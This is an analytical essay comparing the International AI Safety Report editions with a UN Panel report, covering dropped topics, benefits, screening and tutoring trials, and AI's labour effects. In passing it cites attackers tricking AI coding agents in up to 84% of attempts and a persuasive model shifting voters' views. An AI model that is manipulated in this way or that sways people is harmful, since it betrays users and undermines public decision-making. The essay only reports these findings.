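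Human autonomy only partly fits the test. The section draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs too readily, but some of that research is about aviation systems that did not use AI. In another study, clinicians' unaided ability to detect tumours was about 6% lower after several months of AI support, but the AI was probably a task-specific diagnostic tool. Bengio and colleagues attribute some psychological dependence on AI companions to developers optimising them for engagement, which is a commercial decision and doesn't require frontier capabilities.

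Bengio and colleagues may also have included autonomy because it is connected with loss of control, a risk that was certain to stay in the report. In a footnote to the section on loss of control, they describe a "passive" form in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer make important decisions themselves, and they refer readers to the autonomy section for similar scenarios.

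Some of the excluded topics fit the definition better than deepfakes do. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so the R&D divide follows directly from how companies build frontier AI. In 2025, Bengio noted that recent advances had brought general-purpose AI into healthcare and workplace monitoring, which created new privacy risks. Even copyright is linked to safety, because companies facing legal uncertainty share less about their training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to do safety research.

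The definition therefore accounts for the chapter's most severe risks much better than for its selection of other risks. In choosing those, the organisers may have weighed public concern, the available writers, or what governments asked for, but they don't explain how they decided.

### Reactions to the narrower scope

Public objections to the narrowing are hard to find. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins gave the "narrower focus" its own heading in a note on the report but didn't mention any of the removed topics. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* refers to "so-called emerging risks", which could express mild scepticism or just introduce an unfamiliar term.

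Other coverage focused on what the edition contains. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news report from heise online, covered entry-level jobs and the weakening of critical thinking. Computer Weekly linked the findings on workers' share of income to an International Monetary Fund warning about inequality. Journalists were evidently interested in social effects, and they found some to write about in the material on labour markets and autonomy.

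Readers can easily miss the change. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the security think tank BISI, calls the edition "the most comprehensive international scientific assessment" of general-purpose AI risks to date, although the previous edition covered more risks. Readers who don't compare the contents lists would learn that something is missing only if they noticed a sentence in the foreword or a footnote.

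The lack of public criticism is weak evidence that people approved. Reviewers may have objected in comments on the drafts, which are not public. Groups that work on discrimination may also have turned their attention to the UN Panel, whose mandate is broader.

The best defence of the change is that a shorter report can be more rigorous. A team that drops six subjects can check the rest more carefully and needs fewer kinds of specialist. Ministers are also more likely to read a shorter report. The sections on the seven topics that appear in both risk chapters shrank from about 49 pages to 44, so any gain in rigour must come from better use of the pages. Bengio and colleagues added forecasts from work with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from work with the OECD, but these are about what AI will be able to do, so they improve the chapter on capabilities more than the one on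 risks.

The gain in readability is also modest. BISI says the report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, and few ministers will read that much. Most will probably rely on the executive summary, where a paragraph each on bias and privacy would have taken very little space.

### What the UN Panel took up

The United Nations report, published five months after the 2026 edition, allows a first check on whether the Panel covered what the Safety Report left out. The Panel wrote most about market concentration and the R&D divide, the two topics that the Safety Report's footnote omits, and much less about the four topics that the footnote names.

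Market concentration has its own section in the United Nations report. The members explain that one company controls 80% or more of the world market at several steps in the supply chain: ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making those chips, and NVIDIA in designing AI chips. They also discuss the high prices dominant firms can charge and the political power concentration may bring.

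The two current documents cover single points of failure, the other half of the old section, in much less depth. In 2025, Bengio warned that if hospitals and banks all relied on a few AI systems, one bug could disrupt them all at once. The 2026 edition briefly discusses AI agents that fail together because they share a model, but neither document examines the wider danger in detail.

The 2026 Safety Report gives the R&D divide two sections and covers it more broadly than the 2025 edition, which concentrated more on access to the computing power needed to develop AI. It reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15%. It argues that access to AI products isn't enough, because a country that depends on foreign models has little control over their standards and safeguards.

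The United Nations report gives bias only a few sentences in its sections on inequality and human rights. It states that biased AI can lead to discrimination and often affects marginalised people, but it doesn't compare ways of measuring or reducing bias. It covers unequal performance across languages in more detail, with a map and several examples. In one, a translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. This material is valuable, but it won't help an official who wants to know whether a language model treats job applicants of different races equally.

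On privacy, the 2026 Safety Report emphasises surveillance and mass data collection, including the collection of intimate details that people tell AI companions. It mentions only in passing that models can memorise and leak sensitive information, which was a main concern of the 2025 edition. It covers the environment in short passages and lists it among the evidence gaps.

Coverage of copyright has almost disappeared. The United Nations report mentions that legal clarity on copyrighted training data helps countries attract private investment, and elsewhere it raises the question of how copyright law will adapt to AI. Neither passage addresses whether using authors' and artists' work should require their consent or payment, which were both central to the topic in 2025.

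Some of this brevity was unavoidable, because the United Nations report has fewer than 50 pages before its references and covers benefits as well as risks. It could hardly match the 38 pages that the 2025 Safety Report gave to the six topics. But the members chose to cover loss of control, cyberattacks and biological misuse, and they repeatedly cite the 2026 Safety Report. So the two documents overlap on frontier risks, where the Safety Report is already strong, and both give little space to bias, privacy and copyright.

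The 2025 edition may still be more useful than either newer document to an official who wants an international review of bias in general-purpose AI. But work on it ended on 5 December 2024, and the note Bengio added afterwards on newer models, such as OpenAI's o3, doesn't discuss bias.

The Panel could cover some of the missing topics in its thematic briefs. The members plan one on the environment and suggest another on legal and judicial systems, which could cover biased decisions in court. They don't list briefs on bias, privacy or copyright, though they describe the list as open. The Safety Report's organisers could also bring topics back in a third edition. Bengio's foreword presents the narrower focus as one of several changes made "this year". The organisers wouldn't need a new mandate to restore the section on bias, since they removed it without one.

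## Whether benefits belong in a risk assessment

No earlier edition of the Safety Report was meant to assess AI's benefits, so the 2026 edition did not drop the topic. In the interim edition, Bengio wrote that the report "does not aim to comprehensively assess" AI's effects on society, including its many potential benefits, and he used the same wording in 2025. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that their report focuses on risks, though general-purpose AI "can also deliver significant benefits". The UN Panel's members instead promised a "balanced" analysis of risks and opportunities.

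All three editions of the Safety Report explain their focus on risks in roughly the same way, saying that people can enjoy the benefits of AI safely only if someone manages the risks. That is a good reason to study risks, but not to leave out benefits. A measure against a risk can also take away something useful, and a government can't work out from a list of risks how much it would lose.

### What the Panel means by "balanced"

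The United Nations report defines "balanced" as "a commitment to evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This definition concerns how to read evidence, not which topics to cover or how many pages to give each, so a report only on cyberattacks could satisfy it. Bengio had used the word in much the same way in 2024. In his chair's note at the end of the interim edition, he wrote that it was especially important to him to discuss capabilities and risks "in a balanced way", although that edition left benefits out.

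The definition therefore can't determine whether benefits belong in an assessment. The Panel covers them because its mandate includes "opportunities". The word "undue" allows the members to reach a gloomy conclusion where the evidence supports one.

### Dissent in the interim report

The interim edition has a page headed "Differing views", where members of the advisory panel could record any remaining disagreements after seeing a near-final draft. Only one of the 32 members, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, did so. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would reduce the report's influence on policymakers. This is a practical objection, because officials who believe that nothing will help have little reason to act.

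Seoighe wanted future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, along with the regulation that could reduce the risks. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments "a significant omission". He did not ask for a chapter on benefits. Most of the additions he wanted concerned harms and remedies, so his complaint about tone was largely separate from his complaint about coverage. The other 31 members recorded no view, which is weak evidence that they were content, since recording one was optional.

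In the chair's note, Bengio acknowledged that many important issues were "unaddressed or only covered briefly" because time was short. He wanted more detail on the environment and on the global AI divide, which he said prevents people around the world from enjoying the benefits of AI equally. He did not list benefits in general among the possible improvements.

The 2025 edition added one positive sentence, in which Bengio wrote that AI helps people and organisations be more effective "most of the time, in most applications." This may have been a response to Seoighe, but the text doesn't say so. Bengio offers no evidence in that passage for this very broad empirical claim. Authors who leave benefits out of scope still tend to mention them, but without the scrutiny they give to risks.

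### The case for including them

One of the clearest arguments for including benefits comes from Bengio. In a note added to the 2025 edition after OpenAI announced its o3 model, he wrote that policymakers "will often have to weigh potential benefits and risks" of coming advances without much evidence. If so, a report that covers only risks gives them evidence for only half of that task. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Panel's report, he praised it for covering both, calling it honest about AI's "extraordinary promise" and "just as clear-eyed" about the harm, according to the UN text of his remarks.

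Another argument is that delay does harm. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI uses the phrase "missed uses" for the failure to share AI's benefits out of excess caution. Bengio and colleagues make a related point when they warn that governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures. But the idea of missed uses is broader, because even a restriction that works as intended can keep a useful product from people who need it.

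Poorer countries have a further reason to want evidence on benefits, because they need to know what must be in place before a tool works. In UN News' *‘The science is here’*, Amandeep Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, says that benefits arrive where institutions, skills and data already exist. Elsewhere the same technology can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems not designed for them. India's request for "equal attention" to benefits for developing countries reflects a similar concern.

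Ressa also cares about benefits, but she puts the risks first. She told reporters that if the world stays on its present course, "humanity will fail to realise the gains it promises". Someone could accept this and still prefer a report that covers only risks.

### The case for leaving them out

The case against including benefits has fewer named advocates. One argument is that benefits already have enough promoters, since companies want to sell products and growth has become a political slogan. A related worry led Bengio to exclude companies from contributing to the interim edition of the Safety Report, "to avoid conflicts of interest", though the report's opening pages don't make the argument itself. The United Nations report gives some grounds for the worry. It states that a Russian triage assistant reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a "comparable foreign solution". It cites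 an article in the magazine *Scientific Computing World* and doesn't say how many patients were involved or who ran the comparison. Still, claims like this are a reason for independent experts to examine benefits, because promoters have little incentive to do so.

A better argument for leaving benefits out is that the evidence for them differs in kind from the evidence for some risks, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Researchers can count the cancers that a screening programme finds, but they cannot run a trial of an engineered pandemic. If both appear in one summary, readers may give more weight to the benefit because it has a number. This is a good reason to separate the two kinds of evidence, but writers can do that within a single report.

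The Panel's definition of balance does not require equal space for benefits and harms. India's phrase "equal attention" is easily read as requiring it, and a writer who followed that reading would have to pair every harm with a benefit, however strong or weak the evidence for either.

### Why a single balance misleads

Even when the evidence is collected fairly, assessors still have to decide how to compare benefits with harms. The Panel's members write that the benefits of general-purpose AI depend on policy choices, that its harms fall on "specific populations", and that mistakes are "not always reversible". Adding benefits and harms into a single total hides all three points.

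Suppose a country of one million people is considering an AI system for its public services. The system would save 900,000 people $100 each. The other 100,000, who speak a language it handles badly, would lose $300 each. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that permanently destroys something worth $20 billion. The expected value of each effect is its size multiplied by its probability.

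| Effect | Calculation | Expected value | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 900,000 × $100 | +$90 million | Yes |
| Losses to one group | 100,000 × $300 | −$30 million | Mostly, with compensation |
| Permanent failure | 0.001 × $20 billion | −$20 million | No |
| Total | | +$40 million | |

A minister who saw only the total would approve the system. But if everyone shares the cost of a failure equally, each person in the larger group can expect to gain $80 and each person in the smaller group to lose $320. The winners could fully compensate the losers by paying about $33 each, but the total is the same whether or not they do. A dollar also counts equally in the total, whoever gains or loses it. If the losers are poor enough that each dollar they lose should count two and a half times, the total falls to −$5 million.

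The $20 million is misleading too, because the country would never lose that amount. In 999 cases out of 1,000 it gains $60 million, and in the remaining case it loses almost $20 billion. The total also depends on the chance of failure, which nobody knows well. The total is zero when that chance is 0.3%. If expert estimates range from 0.01% to 1%, the total ranges from +$58 million to −$140 million.

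Finally, the total compares only two options, using the system or rejecting it. Suppose a $10 million test could show in advance whether the system would fail. The government could then reject the system only if it would fail, and the expected gain would rise to about $50 million. The test is worth buying because the failure is permanent. If the government could switch the system off and repair the damage, it could learn nearly as much by trying the system.

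An assessment can avoid these problems by reporting the size of each effect, its range of probabilities, who it affects and whether it is reversible. Governments can then decide how much weight to give each effect. The Panel's members don't calculate a single total, but they rarely give this information in the same form for benefits and harms.

### What the mammography trial supports

The best-supported benefit in the United Nations report is AI-assisted breast screening, which uses the kind of task-specific AI behind many measured gains. The report cites a 2026 paper in *The Lancet* by Gommers and colleagues on MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's screening programme.

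The researchers compared AI-supported reading with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also gave the radiologists advice.

The first results were promising but inconclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. False alarms cause anxiety and can lead to unnecessary invasive procedures, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection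 in population-based mammography screening*.

Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, about one more for every 700 women. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year had the same results, waiting a year to adopt AI would mean missing roughly 140 cancers at that round of screening, though doctors would find many of them later.

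Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some cancers would never have caused illness. The position paper argues that the benefit is real, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a woman has received a clear result. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had designed the trial to check that AI-supported reading was no worse. The trial is strong evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers with less work, but it does not establish that the method saves lives.

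They also don't show that every mammography product would do as well. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. It detected 54% of cancers, against 44% for the first human reader. But when they ran it at 12 working sites, they had to adjust the threshold for flagging a case because the new scans differed from the old ones.

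Software updates cause a similar problem. The Swedish MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that buys the current version is therefore getting slightly different software from what the Swedish researchers tested. A country without a screening programme can't expect the Swedish benefit from the software alone.

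### The tutoring trial and the other benefit claims

The Panel's members also describe a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring system that gave hints and guided them step by step, and some without AI. The chatbot improved results during practice by 48% and the tutoring system by 127%.

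Those figures measure how students performed while they had access to AI. On a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring system "reduced the negative effects", which is a much weaker claim than 127% suggests. The members give no figure for the later assessment, although it is the better measure of learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, is largely a warning, yet it is one of the most detailed studies in the Panel's section on benefits.

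The experiment supports the claim that design matters when students use AI to practise mathematics, but it can't show how large the effect would be in other subjects, countries or age groups. The members also cite a trial by Kestin and colleagues whose title reports that AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class, so good results are possible in some settings.

Several other claims are weaker than they look:

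- **Materials science.** The executive summary credits automated laboratories with a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. The body of the report says that they produced more than ten times as much data, which is not the same as ten times as many useful materials.
- **Reading research.** The 60% cut in the work of screening papers comes from a study in the *Journal of Dentistry*. The members do limit the claim to "some settings".
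- **Teaching.** For the claim that well-designed AI tools produce gains when teachers are prepared, the members cite a 2017 paper on the One Laptop per Child programme. Its title concerns laptops, so it is poor support for a claim about AI.
- **Eye disease.** AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The members add that this saved thousands from blindness, but they credit the existing care network as well, and patients needed its treatment.
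- **Food aid.** Households in 12 countries ate better when early warnings triggered help. The help included cash and food, so the result doesn't isolate what AI contributed.

The risk findings have some of the same problems. The members report that attackers could trick AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts, and that one persuasive model moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points in experiments. Both figures are the top of a range, so by the Panel's definition of balance, readers should be as wary of them as of the highest figures for benefits.

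The members' list of evidence gaps is less even. It includes whether productivity gains will spread through the economy, but not whether benefits in health, education or farming carry over from one place to another. The members present the list as examples, so they could add the second question.

### Covering benefits that bear on a safeguard

A risk report can take a middle course by covering only the benefits that help to reduce a risk. Bengio did this in the interim edition, where he included "the beneficial use of general-purpose AI to mitigate risks" among the methods to evaluate. This rule keeps the report short and gives writers a basis for choosing which benefits to include.

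Cyber defence is the clearest case. The same AI system can find a flaw for an attacker to exploit or for a defender to repair, so estimating the risk requires looking at both uses. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

The United Nations report gives evidence that AI models can help defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tools had failed to detect even though they had run the flawed code 5 million times. But a model also turned publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into reliable ways to take full control of a machine.

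Comparing how quickly defenders install repairs with how quickly attackers exploit the same flaws would be better evidence of whether defenders or attackers are ahead than a count of repaired bugs. A repair protects people only after they install it, and an attacker may need just one machine that nobody has updated. Developers also gave these models to a select group of organisations, so defenders outside that group may not share the benefit.

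However, the middle course leaves a gap, because a government judging a safeguard also needs to know what useful activity it would prevent. The Panel's members argue, for example, that a ban on all generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues describe both the safety problems and the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. A restriction could take those benefits away from researchers and businesses with few resources.

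A better rule would therefore include benefits that a safeguard might remove as well as those that reduce a risk. It would cover the Turkish tutoring system, because its design limited a harm, and medical chatbots, if a government proposed to restrict them. It would still leave out most of the evidence on mammography, so a health ministry deciding whether to buy screening software would have to consult the UN Panel or a specialist medical review.

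## Jobs and inequality in the assessments

Finding a cancer early is clearly a benefit, but AI's effects on work are harder to classify. Suppose software makes translators a third more productive. Translators may earn more if lower prices lead clients to order far more translation, but if clients order the same amount, an agency needs only three translators for every four it used to employ.

The result also depends on which tasks the software takes over. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that automating the expert parts of a job tends to open it to more people at lower pay, whereas automating the simple parts leaves fewer workers on higher pay. A program that drafts contracts could therefore bring more people into legal work and lower their wages, while one that only files contracts could do the reverse.

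Employment law, wage bargaining and training also affect what happens to people whose tasks disappear. Labour economists at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD already study this, so a safety assessment needs a reason to cover it too. The two full editions of the Safety Report and the UN Panel's Preliminary Report all cover it, under different headings.

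### A risk in one series, a question of distribution in the other

| | Safety Report, 2025 | Safety Report, 2026 | UN Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | Economic implications |
| Main concern | Job losses and lower wages if AI advances quickly | Protecting workers without losing productivity gains | Who receives the gains |
| Effects on jobs so far | Mixed, with few firms reporting changes in staff numbers | None on overall employment, some decline for early-career workers | Mixed and dependent on institutions |
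| Data annotators | A paragraph in the section on the R&D divide | Absent from the labour section | Named in the list of evidence gaps |

In 2025, Bengio documented in detail how losing a job harms people. Even after they find new work, displaced workers earn 5–30% less for as long as 20 years. Their risk of dying rises by 50–100% in the year after they lose the job, and studies link job loss to depression and to worse school results for their children. He added that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to work.

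None of this is in the labour section of the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues write that earlier waves of automation caused significant hardship for displaced workers but were followed by strong wage gains for many workers. They still class the subject as a systemic risk. The figures on health and earnings were the best evidence in either edition that losing a job is a serious harm, so the 2026 edition makes a weaker case for that label than the 2025 edition did.

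The UN Panel's members call distribution the "core unresolved question", by which they mean who receives the gains from AI and what happens to workers and developing economies. They also advise against thinking mainly about displacement, because economies create new kinds of work. In the body of their report, they say that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs of a kind that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary has "over 60%", changes the year to 1945 and omits the country. Neither version shows that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

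How authors frame the subject affects what they look for. The Panel's members discuss the tax revenue that would be lost if income moved from wages to capital, which an author who starts from lost jobs could easily miss. But the two groups are about equally uncertain about employment, and the Panel's members say that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion" about the shape of the effects.

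### The payroll study of young Americans

Both the 2026 Safety Report and the UN report rely on evidence that AI has reduced employment among young workers. The UN report's figure of roughly 15% comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026).

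The three Stanford economists merged these records with scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI. According to a Brookings review, several prominent studies take this approach. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could perform or assist with its tasks, which does not mean the job is about to disappear. For each age group, the economists then compared employment in more and less exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

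Such a comparison could mislead if the companies that employ many young programmers were in trouble for other reasons, such as high interest rates. The economists therefore controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm, and still found a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. The result held when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. Employment fell mostly in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and pay changed much less than employment.

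In a revision published six weeks after the UN report, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19%, using data to June 2026. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no evidence of widespread job losses. The 15% estimate used data to July 2025, according to Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*, so the gap grew by about four percentage points in eleven months. An annual assessment cannot keep up with such changes, but it could refer officials to the monthly figures in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

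The 19% measures how far employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen behind employment of people the same age in less exposed ones. It is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. With a 19% gap, exposed employment would have fallen by about 11% if less exposed employment grew by 10%, but would have grown by about 1% if less exposed employment grew by 25%.

The gap may also not be entirely due to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, disputed the finding as soon as it appeared. The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) cautions in its summary that the gap is smaller after allowing for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The paper presents its results as a description of what happened, not as proof of what caused it.

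New companies are another possible problem. The charts that SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reproduces from the study use only firms that appear in the ADP data throughout a five-year period, so they would miss any young people hired by, for example, an AI business founded in 2024.

Even so, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), also a study of American workers, reports a similar result. Employment of people under 30 grew 21 log points, or about 19%, less in the quarter most exposed to AI than in the least exposed quarter. The close match with the Stanford figure is partly luck, since the age ranges and measures of exposure differ. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained jobs over the same period.

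That study also shows that the decline happened because employers hired fewer young people from outside employment, while young people already in these occupations were no more likely to leave. The evidence on health and earnings in the 2025 edition of the Safety Report concerns people who lost a job, so it does not apply directly to graduates who were never hired. Their losses are also harder to trace because no employer has a record of them.

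### Why the Danish result can also be right

The Danish data that the UN report sets beside the American decline come from Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The two economists surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with those who did not, and also drew on differences between employers that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't. They ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1%.

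The Danish results on pay and hours cover people who already had jobs, whereas the American decline seems to come mainly from people whom employers did not hire. A survey of current workers can't include applicants who were turned down.

A large fall in employment in one age group can also have little effect on total employment. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment, so a fall of 8% among them reduces the total by about 2%. If older graduates gain jobs at the same time, the total may hardly change. Timing could matter too, since the Danish surveys ended about a year and a half before the latest American data.

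The Panel's members prefer another explanation, calling the difference between the two countries "evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments". This explanation is plausible, because Danish workers have stronger unions and more help with retraining, but the two studies are poor evidence for it. Bengio and colleagues cite an American study that, like the Danish one, found no relationship between AI and overall employment, and the Stanford economists found no general displacement either. Results therefore differ within the United States, depending on whether researchers study all workers or only the youngest. Testing the effect of institutions would require comparing the same age group and occupations in both countries over the same period.

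Neither study provides much evidence about what more capable AI will do. Bengio and colleagues also point out that most research relies on exposure because few countries collect data on who actually uses AI in each occupation.

### Forecasts from under 1% to a tenfold rise

The Panel's members say that macroeconomic forecasts "span an order of magnitude". At the low end, AI raises total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by less than 1% over ten years. In intermediate forecasts, gross domestic product is 5–7% higher after the same period. The members also cite a scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and including it makes the range far wider than one order of magnitude.

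They attribute much of the disagreement to assumptions about how widely firms adopt AI and whether it creates new tasks for people. An example with invented numbers shows the effect of adoption. If AI cuts the cost of 5% of the economy's work by 15%, the total saving is 0.75%. If it cuts the cost of 25% of the work by 25%, the saving is about 6%. Most of that difference comes from the share of work affected, so two economists who agree on how AI affects a typical task can still reach very different totals.

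In the full-automation scenario, by contrast, workers' share of national income falls from about 60% towards zero once AI performs more than about 80% of tasks. Until then, employers still need people for the remaining tasks, which can keep wages up, but after that too many people may be competing for too little work. Whether to plan for this depends on how likely AI is to reach that level, and the members don't give a probability.

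To narrow the range, the members use a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters. In the text, they describe the median forecast for 2030, about 1.2% a year, as AI's contribution to American productivity. But in a footnote they call it total factor productivity growth, which would also include every other source of efficiency. If the footnote is right, the respondents expect a smaller effect from AI than the text suggests. The median rises to 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly.

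According to the footnote, most of the experts' disagreement also remained when they were asked to assume the same rate of AI progress, so they differed mainly about how the economy would respond. This affects who should assess labour markets. Bengio and colleagues instead attribute many disagreements among economists to assumptions about whether AI will eventually perform nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people.

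Both accounts could be right, because the survey looks only to 2030 and Bengio and colleagues write about the long run. For the next few years, labour economists may have more to contribute than people who test AI models. Over a longer period, wage forecasts depend heavily on forecasts of AI capabilities, which are the Safety Report's main strength.

### Workers missing from the evidence

Data annotators label images, rate chatbots' answers and remove disturbing material so that developers can train AI models. In the 2025 edition, Bengio describes this as "ghost work" because it is mostly hidden from the product's users. Firms outsource much of it to low- and middle-income countries, where it offers some people an opportunity but few protections. Platforms move between countries in search of cheaper labour. Some annotators have to look at graphic content, which can cause post-traumatic stress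 disorder.

Bengio put this paragraph in the section on the R&D divide, which he and his colleagues removed in 2026. Their labour section covers how AI affects other workers but omits the people who help to build it. This may be partly because they define systemic risks as arising from deployment, whereas annotators' trauma happens during development.

The UN report lists data annotation among its evidence gaps, as one stage of a supply chain that runs from mining to hardware disposal, and says only that this chain needs further investigation. The total number of workers and their pay in different countries do need further investigation. But in 2025 Bengio cited six studies of annotators' working conditions and mental health, so the Panel could already have reported something about these. Annotation would also be a good test of the Panel's interest in "good jobs", because AI created these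 jobs and their quality is often poor.

Informal workers, such as street vendors and day labourers without contracts, are also missing, because the Stanford and Danish studies depend on payroll or government records that contain little or nothing about them. The Panel's members warn that the economic evidence is biased towards rich countries, large firms and formal work, and may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. They cite ILO and World Bank research showing that exposure to generative AI in Latin America is concentrated among educated city dwellers with formal jobs.

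Low exposure would protect informal workers from direct replacement, but it also means they gain less from the technology. They could still suffer indirectly, for example if clerks who lose formal jobs start selling goods on the street and compete with existing vendors. Exposure scores can't measure this effect because they describe the tasks within each occupation, not movement between occupations.

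### Inequality between and within countries

AI could affect as many as 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, according to an estimate that both editions of the Safety Report cite. The estimate includes jobs that AI would improve, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that poorer countries have less to worry about. The Safety Report also cites a study in which AI adds more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries.

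Poorer countries could also lose work they now do for richer ones. If a British bank can answer customers' questions with AI at home, it has less reason to pay for a call centre abroad. Bengio names customer service and copywriting among the outsourced services most at risk. But he says AI could also help skilled workers in developing countries compete with better-paid people elsewhere for remote jobs. There is too little evidence to tell which effect will be larger.

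Within countries, studies of individual tasks often suggest that AI reduces inequality. In one study that Bengio cites, customer service agents became 14% more productive on average. Less experienced workers often gain most from AI tools. But a company may share little of that gain with its staff. Labour's share of global income fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022, and a tenth of earners typically receive most of the income from capital. AI could therefore narrow the income gap between call-centre workers while widening the gap between them and the company's shareholders.

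Gender received more attention in 2025 than it has since. Bengio cited an estimate that the share of women's jobs at risk from automation is twice the share of men's, and a review of ten studies in which women were about 25% less likely than men to use generative AI. Neither the 2026 labour section nor the Panel's section on the economy discusses these gaps.

### Requests from unions, governments and the ILO

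Unions have asked for more attention to how employers use AI as well as to how many jobs it replaces. Before the Bletchley summit, they objected to firing by algorithm and to the lack of worker representation. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report partly addressed the first complaint. It described software that assigns tasks, monitors productivity and influences decisions to dismiss people, and reported that this software often harms workers' well-being. Most of this software is task-specific AI, which is slightly outside the report's scope. The 2026 labour section doesn't cover such software.

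The second complaint still applies. Neither edition lists a trade union among its civil-society reviewers, although NASSCOM, which represents India's software and outsourcing companies, reviewed the 2026 draft. The organisers did recruit labour economists. Daron Acemoglu of MIT was a senior adviser to both editions, and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the IMF advised on the first.

The ILO's influence is clearest in its research, such as the Latin American work that the Panel's members cite. The ILO had no nominee of its own on the 2025 advisory panel, where the envoy Amandeep Gill represented the whole United Nations system.

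Developing countries have mostly asked about access and skills, as the Group of 77 did in the negotiations over the UN Panel. Both affect jobs, since a country without computing power or trained staff will find it hard to build its own AI industry, but the requests don't include a study of job displacement. The European Union proposed a thematic brief on labour markets, but the Panel's members don't list one among the briefs they name.

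### Whether job losses are a safety matter

The main objection to covering jobs in a safety assessment is that nothing has to go wrong for AI to replace a worker. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has malfunctioned, and a criminal who uses it to write malware has misused it. But a chatbot that answers customers' questions well enough to replace a call centre is working as its developer intended. The customers may pay less, and governments have long experience with unemployment benefits and retraining. On this view, the Safety Report devotes pages to a subject that other institutions know better.

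Some reply that an ordinary economic change could become a crisis if it is large and fast enough. Bengio argued in 2025 that if AI improves gradually over several decades, wages will probably change incrementally, but that if it improves rapidly, wages could fall suddenly within one decade. AI agents that complete whole projects could leave even less time to adjust. A government that depends on income tax might lose revenue just as more people needed support.

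There is some evidence that AI use is spreading quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. But in an American survey that Bengio cited, 27% of firms using AI said that it had replaced some workers' tasks, while only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those had increased it. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since then, with no sudden break.

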